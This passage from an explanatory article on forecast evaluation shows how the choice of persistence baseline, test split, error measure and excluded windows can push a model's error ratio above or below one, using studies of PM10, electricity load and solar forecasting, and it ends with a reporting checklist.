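A user who needs a single number for tomorrow has good reason to choose persistence when the model's ratio is clearly above one, provided that the test period resembles the days ahead and the error measure reflects how much different errors matter to the user. Under the same conditions, persistence is also the better choice when the ratio is near one, because it needs no fitted model. Clark, in the online discussion *Clark-McCracken test*, likewise advises forecasting with the smaller model if it is the true one, because the larger model's estimation errors make it less accurate.

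But users rarely have to choose between the model and persistence. They can average the two forecasts equally, which avoids having to estimate a weight. The equal average has a lower RMSE than persistence whenever the best weight on the model is above a quarter. With a ratio of 1.2, this requires a correlation below 0.65 between the two forecasts' errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the equal average has an RMSE 11% below that of persistence, compared with 13% for the best weight. If the ratio is above one at night and below one in the morning, users can also take persistence for the night and the model for the morning.

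Average error may also leave out something the user cares about. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out that the Diebold-Mariano test concerns average accuracy and treats unusually good and bad periods alike. A grid operator might accept a slightly larger average error to avoid long runs of bad forecasts during a heatwave.

When under-forecasting and over-forecasting have different costs, a model with a ratio above one can be the better choice. In the example with outcomes of 60, 100 and 300, suppose that each unit of unmet demand costs a shop €9 and each unsold unit costs €1. The expected cost is €540 if the shop orders the persistence forecast of 60, €360 if it orders the model's 120, and €180 if it orders 300. Ordering the model's forecast is a third cheaper than ordering the persistence forecast, despite the model's nMAPE of 2.43 and relative MAE of 1.20.

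## How the choice of baseline and test moves a result across one

Before computing a ratio, an evaluator has to choose which days to test on, how often to refit the model and which naive forecast to put in the denominator. The same model can have a ratio below one under some choices and above one under others. Several studies have measured this effect by scoring the same models on the same series in different ways.

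### One split or 47 in Elche

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* covers forecasts of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at a monitoring station in Elche in south-eastern Spain. The researchers had 2,350 daily averages from 2017 to 2024 and forecast one to seven days ahead, with last-value persistence as the baseline.

They tested XGBoost, a tree-building method like LightGBM, in two ways. For the *static split*, they trained it once on 1,645 days from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 325 days from 2023. Its skill was between 0.231 and 0.299 across the seven horizons, so its ratio was between 0.70 and 0.77, well below one.

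For the *rolling-origin* test, they trained the model on data from 2017 to 2019, tested it on the next month, added that month to the training data and repeated this until the end of 2023. Forty-seven months had enough data to count. They ran the same test on SARIMA, a classical statistical model, with a weekly cycle. They chose its form from the 2017 to 2019 data and kept its parameters fixed.

| Horizon | XGBoost ratio, rolling origins | SARIMA ratio, rolling origins |
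|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| 2 days | about 1 | below 1 |
| 3 days | 1.02 | below 1 |
| 4 days | about 1 | below 1 |
| 5 to 7 days | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.80 at six days, 0.81 at seven |

One day ahead, XGBoost went from beating persistence by at least 23% to losing to it by 19%. XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months, so a few bad months do not explain the loss. SARIMA did better than XGBoost at every horizon, but the researchers give no static-split result for it, so they demonstrate a reversal only between XGBoost and persistence.

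### What else differed between the two tests

Refitting every month should help a model, so the loss probably comes from other differences between the tests. The static split covers only 2023, while the rolling test covers four years. XGBoost also had much less training data in the early months of the rolling test, since the station had usable readings for only 51% of days in 2017.

The averaging may also differ. The researchers describe averaging monthly skill scores, which gives a calm month as much weight as a month with Saharan dust, when PM10 can reach ten times its usual level. But their published pseudocode pools the errors of all months before dividing.

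The pseudocode also gives persistence more recent data than the model. For a forecast issued on day $t$, the model uses readings up to day $t-1$, but persistence copies the reading from day $t$. Suppose the autocorrelation is 0.6 at one day and shrinks by the same factor each further day. One day ahead, the best mix of the latest reading and the average has a ratio of 0.89. If the mix has to use the previous day's reading instead, its ratio rises to 1.04. Seven days ahead, the ratio is 0.72 with or without the delay. A one-day delay can therefore push even a very good model above one at the shortest horizon and have almost no effect at the longest. The delay probably doesn't fully explain XGBoost's 1.19, because SARIMA reached 0.97, presumably with the same delay.

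### The predictability horizon

The researchers summarise each model by its *predictability horizon*, the largest horizon at which its skill is positive:

$$H^* = \max\{h : S(h) > 0\}$$

$H^*$ is 7 for XGBoost in the static test and for SARIMA in the rolling test. It is also 7 for XGBoost in the rolling test, even though XGBoost did worse than persistence at one and three days, because $H^*$ depends only on the last horizon with positive skill. If XGBoost's skill at two days was slightly above zero, its ratio crossed one three times in a week, and $H^*$ does not reflect those crossings.

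Counting only the unbroken run of positive skill from the first day would give XGBoost 0 and SARIMA 7. But that rule would also give 0 to the Mumbai radar network, which did worse than persistence at the first step but clearly better an hour later. The researchers advise reading $H^*$ alongside the full curve of skill against horizon.

The choice of baseline can also inflate $H^*$. Last-value persistence is weak at seven days, where SARIMA's ratio is 0.81. For a stationary series, the ratio for a constant forecast of the long-run average approaches 0.71 as the autocorrelation falls to zero. That forecast would have beaten SARIMA at seven days if the autocorrelation at that horizon was below about 0.23. The researchers do not report the autocorrelation, but they acknowledge that averages and seasonal forecasts may be harder to beat at long horizons.

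### The same comparison at 790 stations

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, tested whether the Elche result was typical. They used the same three forecasts (persistence, SARIMA and XGBoost) at 425 PM10 stations in Europe and 365 in the United States. They removed the main flaw in the Elche comparison by scoring the static and rolling tests on identical targets, using forecasts issued at the start of each month over the last two years of each record. They trained the static models on the first 75% of the earlier history and refitted the rolling models every month.

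The winner counted as changed at a station if the two tests had different best forecasts on at least four of the seven horizons. This happened at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. But only 0.9% of the European stations switched from XGBoost to persistence, as Elche did. XGBoost won both tests at 55.5% of the European stations, and persistence won the rolling test at 8.0%.

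When Monahan and da Silva reran the Elche comparison, the winner did not change, and the station was in the most stable tenth of the European group. They reproduced the original reversal only when they applied a strict data-completeness rule. The ratio of 1.19 in Elche may therefore be due as much to how missing days were handled as to rolling origins.

They also measured how much rankings change when the type of test stays the same, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for a complete reversal. Switching between static and rolling tests in Europe gave an average of 0.80. Moving the monthly refitting date by fifteen days gave 0.23 and changed the winner at 4.9% of stations. An earlier version of the refitting check also changed which days they scored, and it gave 0.72. Different test days had moved the rankings almost as much as a different type of test, which is a reason to distrust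 any comparison between a ratio from 2023 and one from 2020 to 2023.

The forecasts at most stations were also close in accuracy. After correcting for multiple tests, Monahan and da Silva found a significant difference at only 83 of the 425 European stations. Each station had only about 24 forecasts per horizon, so a few days could decide the ranking. Adding six more models raised the share of stations where the winner changed, from 35.3% to 60.2%, because more models were nearly tied for first place.

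Monahan and da Silva rightly regard both tests as legitimate, but they suit different uses. A city that will refit its model every month should look at the rolling result, and one that will install a model and leave it unchanged for two years should look at the static result.

Short tests add to the problem. Lago and colleagues criticise the common practice in electricity price research of testing on four weeks, one from each season. A researcher could pick weeks without price spikes, and even weeks chosen honestly would usually miss rare events, such as several power plants being down for maintenance at once.

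### Changing only the baseline

ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, changed only the denominator of the error ratio and kept the forecasts and test days the same. The forecasts came from two time-series foundation models, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, and covered hourly electricity load 24 and 168 hours ahead. The eight load series came from three zones of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, three Portuguese meters, the Australian state of Victoria and one French household. Each case was one series in one calendar quarter at one horizon. Two quarters of the household data had too many gaps, which left 30 cases per horizon.

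The study compares each model with weekly persistence and with a *selected reference*. To pick the selected reference, ChandraMohan scored four naive forecasts on 42 days before the test and kept the one with the lowest MAE:

- daily persistence, which repeats the last observed 24 hours
- weekly persistence
- the mixture of the two that Lago and colleagues considered, which depends on the day of the week
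- a weighted average of daily and weekly persistence, with the weight also chosen on the earlier data

A week separated those 42 days from the 42 test days. ChandraMohan counted a *clear win* when the block bootstrap favoured the model with both one-week and two-week blocks.

| Horizon | Model | Clear wins against weekly persistence | Clear wins against selected reference | Median gain against weekly persistence | Median gain against selected reference |
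|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| 24 hours | Chronos-2 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| 168 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| 168 hours | Chronos-2 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

For forecasts one day ahead, the change of baseline halved Bolt's median gain but barely changed its number of clear wins, because the models' margins over the baseline were large. Their margins were smaller a week ahead, and Bolt lost a third of its clear wins.

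For example, in the last quarter of the year in Tetouan's Zone 3, weekly persistence had an MAE of 921.0, the selected reference 607.4 and Bolt 543.8. Bolt's ratio is 0.59 against weekly persistence and 0.90 against the selected reference. Chronos-2, with an MAE of 523.3, has ratios of 0.57 and 0.86. Both models stay below one with either baseline, but a forecast with an MAE between 607.4 and 921.0 would be below one against weekly persistence and above one against the selected reference. An MAE of 700 gives ratios of 0.76 and 1.15.

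The selected reference was not always harder to beat than weekly persistence. For forecasts a week ahead, its MAE was lower than that of weekly persistence in 21 of the 30 test windows, higher in five and the same in four. In Tetouan's Zone 1, in the same quarter, the selected reference was the rule that had worked best over 42 earlier days, but over the next 42 days its MAE was 865.8, against 814.0 for weekly persistence. A forecast with an MAE of 840 would have a ratio of 0.97 against the selected reference and 1.03 against weekly persistence.

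ChandraMohan also trained two conventional models on each series, a regularised linear regression and LightGBM, and kept whichever did better on the earlier data. With one unusual Portuguese meter excluded, the chosen model did worse than the selected reference in 19 of 26 cases a day ahead and 22 of 26 a week ahead. Its ratios were above one in these cases even though it learned a correction to weekly persistence and could have matched that baseline by learning no correction. The models had only 28 or 84 days of recent forecasts to learn from, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained local model could do.

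The evidence is limited because the eight series are related to one another and ChandraMohan had looked at results for the last quarter before designing the full study. The direction of the effect is still hardly in doubt, because dividing the same errors by a smaller number gives a larger ratio.

### A meter that repeats itself

Like the aluminium smelter, the unusual Portuguese meter, T3, has a baseline with almost no error. In 99.4% of the hours of 2014, its reading equals the one a week earlier. A model with a tiny error can therefore have a very high ratio, and the ratio is undefined in a six-week window where every reading equals the one a week earlier.

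ChandraMohan reports the meter separately, leaves out the undefined ratios and uses medians, so a few enormous ratios cannot distort the summary. T3 is also the only series on which the conventional models beat either Chronos model, because they start from weekly persistence, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Customers rarely use exactly the same power at the same hour every week, so it is worth checking whether somebody filled gaps in the data by copying, in which case the denominator reflects the copying.

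### When "seasonal naive" means the last value

Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), in *IND-Eval*, assembled 187 forecasting tasks from industrial sources such as oil wells, a tablet press and a metro train's air compressor. They divided each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test data and averaged the ratios with a geometric mean. Last-value persistence, scored the same way, had an overall ratio of 1.217, so it looks about a fifth worse than seasonal naive.

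| Source | Last-value persistence relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|
| Electricity meters | 2.050 |
| Solar plants | 1.740 |
| Electricity transformers | 1.280 |
| A microgrid in New Mexico | 1.280 |
| The five other sources | 1.000 |

The five sources with a ratio of exactly 1.000 have no regular cycle that fits all their data, so Haugland and colleagues set the season to a single step. Seasonal naive then repeats the latest reading, just as last-value persistence does. The two baselines are identical in 161 of the 187 tasks, including the daily and weekly versions of the electricity and solar data, so most of the ratios averaged into the overall 1.217 are exactly 1. On the six electricity tasks with a daily season, the ratio works out at about 2.6.

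Readers can use these figures to convert one ratio into another. On the electricity meters, Chronos-2 has a ratio of 0.680 to seasonal naive, and dividing by 2.050 gives 0.33 against last-value persistence. A model advertised as 40% better than last-value persistence on these meters has a ratio of 0.6 × 2.050, or 1.23, against seasonal naive. On the oil wells, a model advertised the same way would have a ratio of 0.6 against either baseline.

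The choice of test windows can also move the ratio across one. For most oil-well events, Haugland and colleagues drop a window if every sensor hardly moves from shortly before the forecast to the end of the target period. They acknowledge that this rule uses the outcomes. Persistence is nearly perfect in the dropped windows. Suppose persistence has an MAE of 0.1 in calm windows and 2.0 in active ones, and a model has 0.5 and 1.5. On active windows alone, the ratio is 0.75. If the test also includes three calm windows for every active one, the pooled ratio is 3.0 / 2.3, or 1.30. Dropping calm windows is reasonable for comparing models on eventful data, but the resulting ratio does not apply to an operator whose wells are calm most of the time.

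Some of the test series may also have been in the models' training data. Haugland and colleagues found that the official documentation for Chronos-2 lists the collection of Portuguese electricity meters as a training source, and ChandraMohan's three Portuguese meters come from that collection. Chronos-2's developers say they excluded the test portions used by a large public benchmark, but that exclusion may not cover other test periods.

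### The hardest baseline depends on the error measure

Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, compared naive forecasts of sunlight at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda, a plain in south-eastern South America. They tested clear-sky persistence, the average of several recent clear-sky index values, climatology, and the best mix of persistence and climatology. As a check, they added a regression on the last five readings. The test year was 2020.

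With hourly data, the mix had by far the lowest RMSE of the naive forecasts at every horizon, almost as low as the regression's. Plain clear-sky persistence was competitive on MAE up to about three hours ahead. Climatology did poorly on both measures, especially MAE. With ten-minute data, the average of recent index values came close to the mix on RMSE for roughly the first hour, and it had the lowest MAE when the number of averaged values suited the horizon.

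The distribution of the data probably explains the difference. Suppose the clear-sky index is 1.0 in 70% of hours and 0.4 in the cloudy rest, so its average is 0.82. Always forecasting 0.82 gives an RMSE of 0.275 and an MAE of 0.252. Always forecasting 1.0 gives an RMSE of 0.329 and an MAE of 0.18. Dividing the second forecast's errors by the first's gives ratios of 1.20 on RMSE and 0.71 on MAE. A mix that leans towards the average does well on squared errors and less well on absolute ones, because the mean minimises squared error and the median, here 1.0, minimises absolute error.

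A single baseline will therefore often be hard to beat on one measure and easy to beat on the other. A model that beats the mix on MAE may still lose to clear-sky persistence on forecasts two hours ahead.

### The hardest reference or a familiar one

The argument for Murphy's rule, to use the most accurate naive method, is that a weaker baseline gives the model credit for accuracy anyone could get from a better naive method. In *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), Dazhi Yang applies this argument to forecasts at 32 sites around the world and recommends the mix to avoid exaggerating skill. Yang complained in a press release from AIP Publishing that "all papers claim superiority". Yang and colleagues recommend the same mix and add that a single standard would let forecasters compare results across places and periods.

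The reasons for using a fixed, simple baseline are mostly practical. Nobody knows in advance which naive forecast will be hardest to beat, as Zone 1 in Tetouan shows, and choosing it after the test gives the baseline an advantage no real forecaster would have. Ratios from different papers also can't be compared if each research group picks its own baseline. Changing the baseline doesn't change the ranking of models on one market, as Lago and colleagues point out, but a weak baseline can put all of their ratios below one.

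The mix need not be awkward to compute, since Alonso-Suárez and colleagues got only slightly different results when they estimated it from 2019 data and from the test year itself. They describe the choice of benchmark as a compromise between a stronger new one and one that everybody already uses, and they prefer the mix because it is simple and hard to beat. That seems right for sunlight, but electricity load has no equally settled candidate. ChandraMohan's selected reference did worse than plain weekly persistence in a sixth of the week-ahead windows.

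Evaluators can divide by the familiar baseline, so that the ratio is comparable with other work, and report the errors of the other naive forecasts next to it. Readers can then see whether any of those forecasts beats the model.

### What a report has to state

A review of solar forecasting, *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, notes that reported gains shrink when researchers compare methods on the same data under the same rules. Most published ratios leave out some of the rules. To interpret a ratio, a reader needs to know:

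- The exact rule for the baseline, including which past observation it copies at each horizon and how recent that observation could be.
- Whether the evaluator fixed the baseline before seeing the test results.
- The error measure, and the measure that the model's training minimised.
- The errors of the model and of several naive forecasts in the original units, at each horizon. With these, a reader can compute any other ratio and spot a denominator near zero.
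- The test dates, the times of day and spacing of the forecast origins, and how often the evaluator refitted the model.
- What the test excluded, such as low sun, missing days or calm windows, and whether the exclusion depended on the outcomes.
- Whether the evaluator pooled errors before dividing or averaged ratios afterwards, and with which mean.
- A range for the ratio that allows for overlapping forecasts, and the block length behind it.
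- For a pretrained model, whether the test series could have been in its training data.

This fits in a short paragraph. For the region whose demand follows a smooth daily wave, with an invented test year and range, it might read:

> We forecast demand six hours ahead, every hour from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026, and excluded no hours. We refitted the model monthly on earlier data to minimise squared error. Pooled RMSE was 42 MW for the model, 158 MW for last-value persistence and 68 MW for daily persistence. Relative to daily persistence, which we chose as the reference before the test, the model's nRMSE was 0.62 (95% range 0.58 to 0.66, using weekly blocks).

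A reader who thinks last-value persistence is the right baseline can divide 42 by 158 and get 0.27. A reader whose own model has an RMSE of 75 MW on the same hours can see that it beats a forecast that repeats the latest reading but not one that repeats yesterday's.
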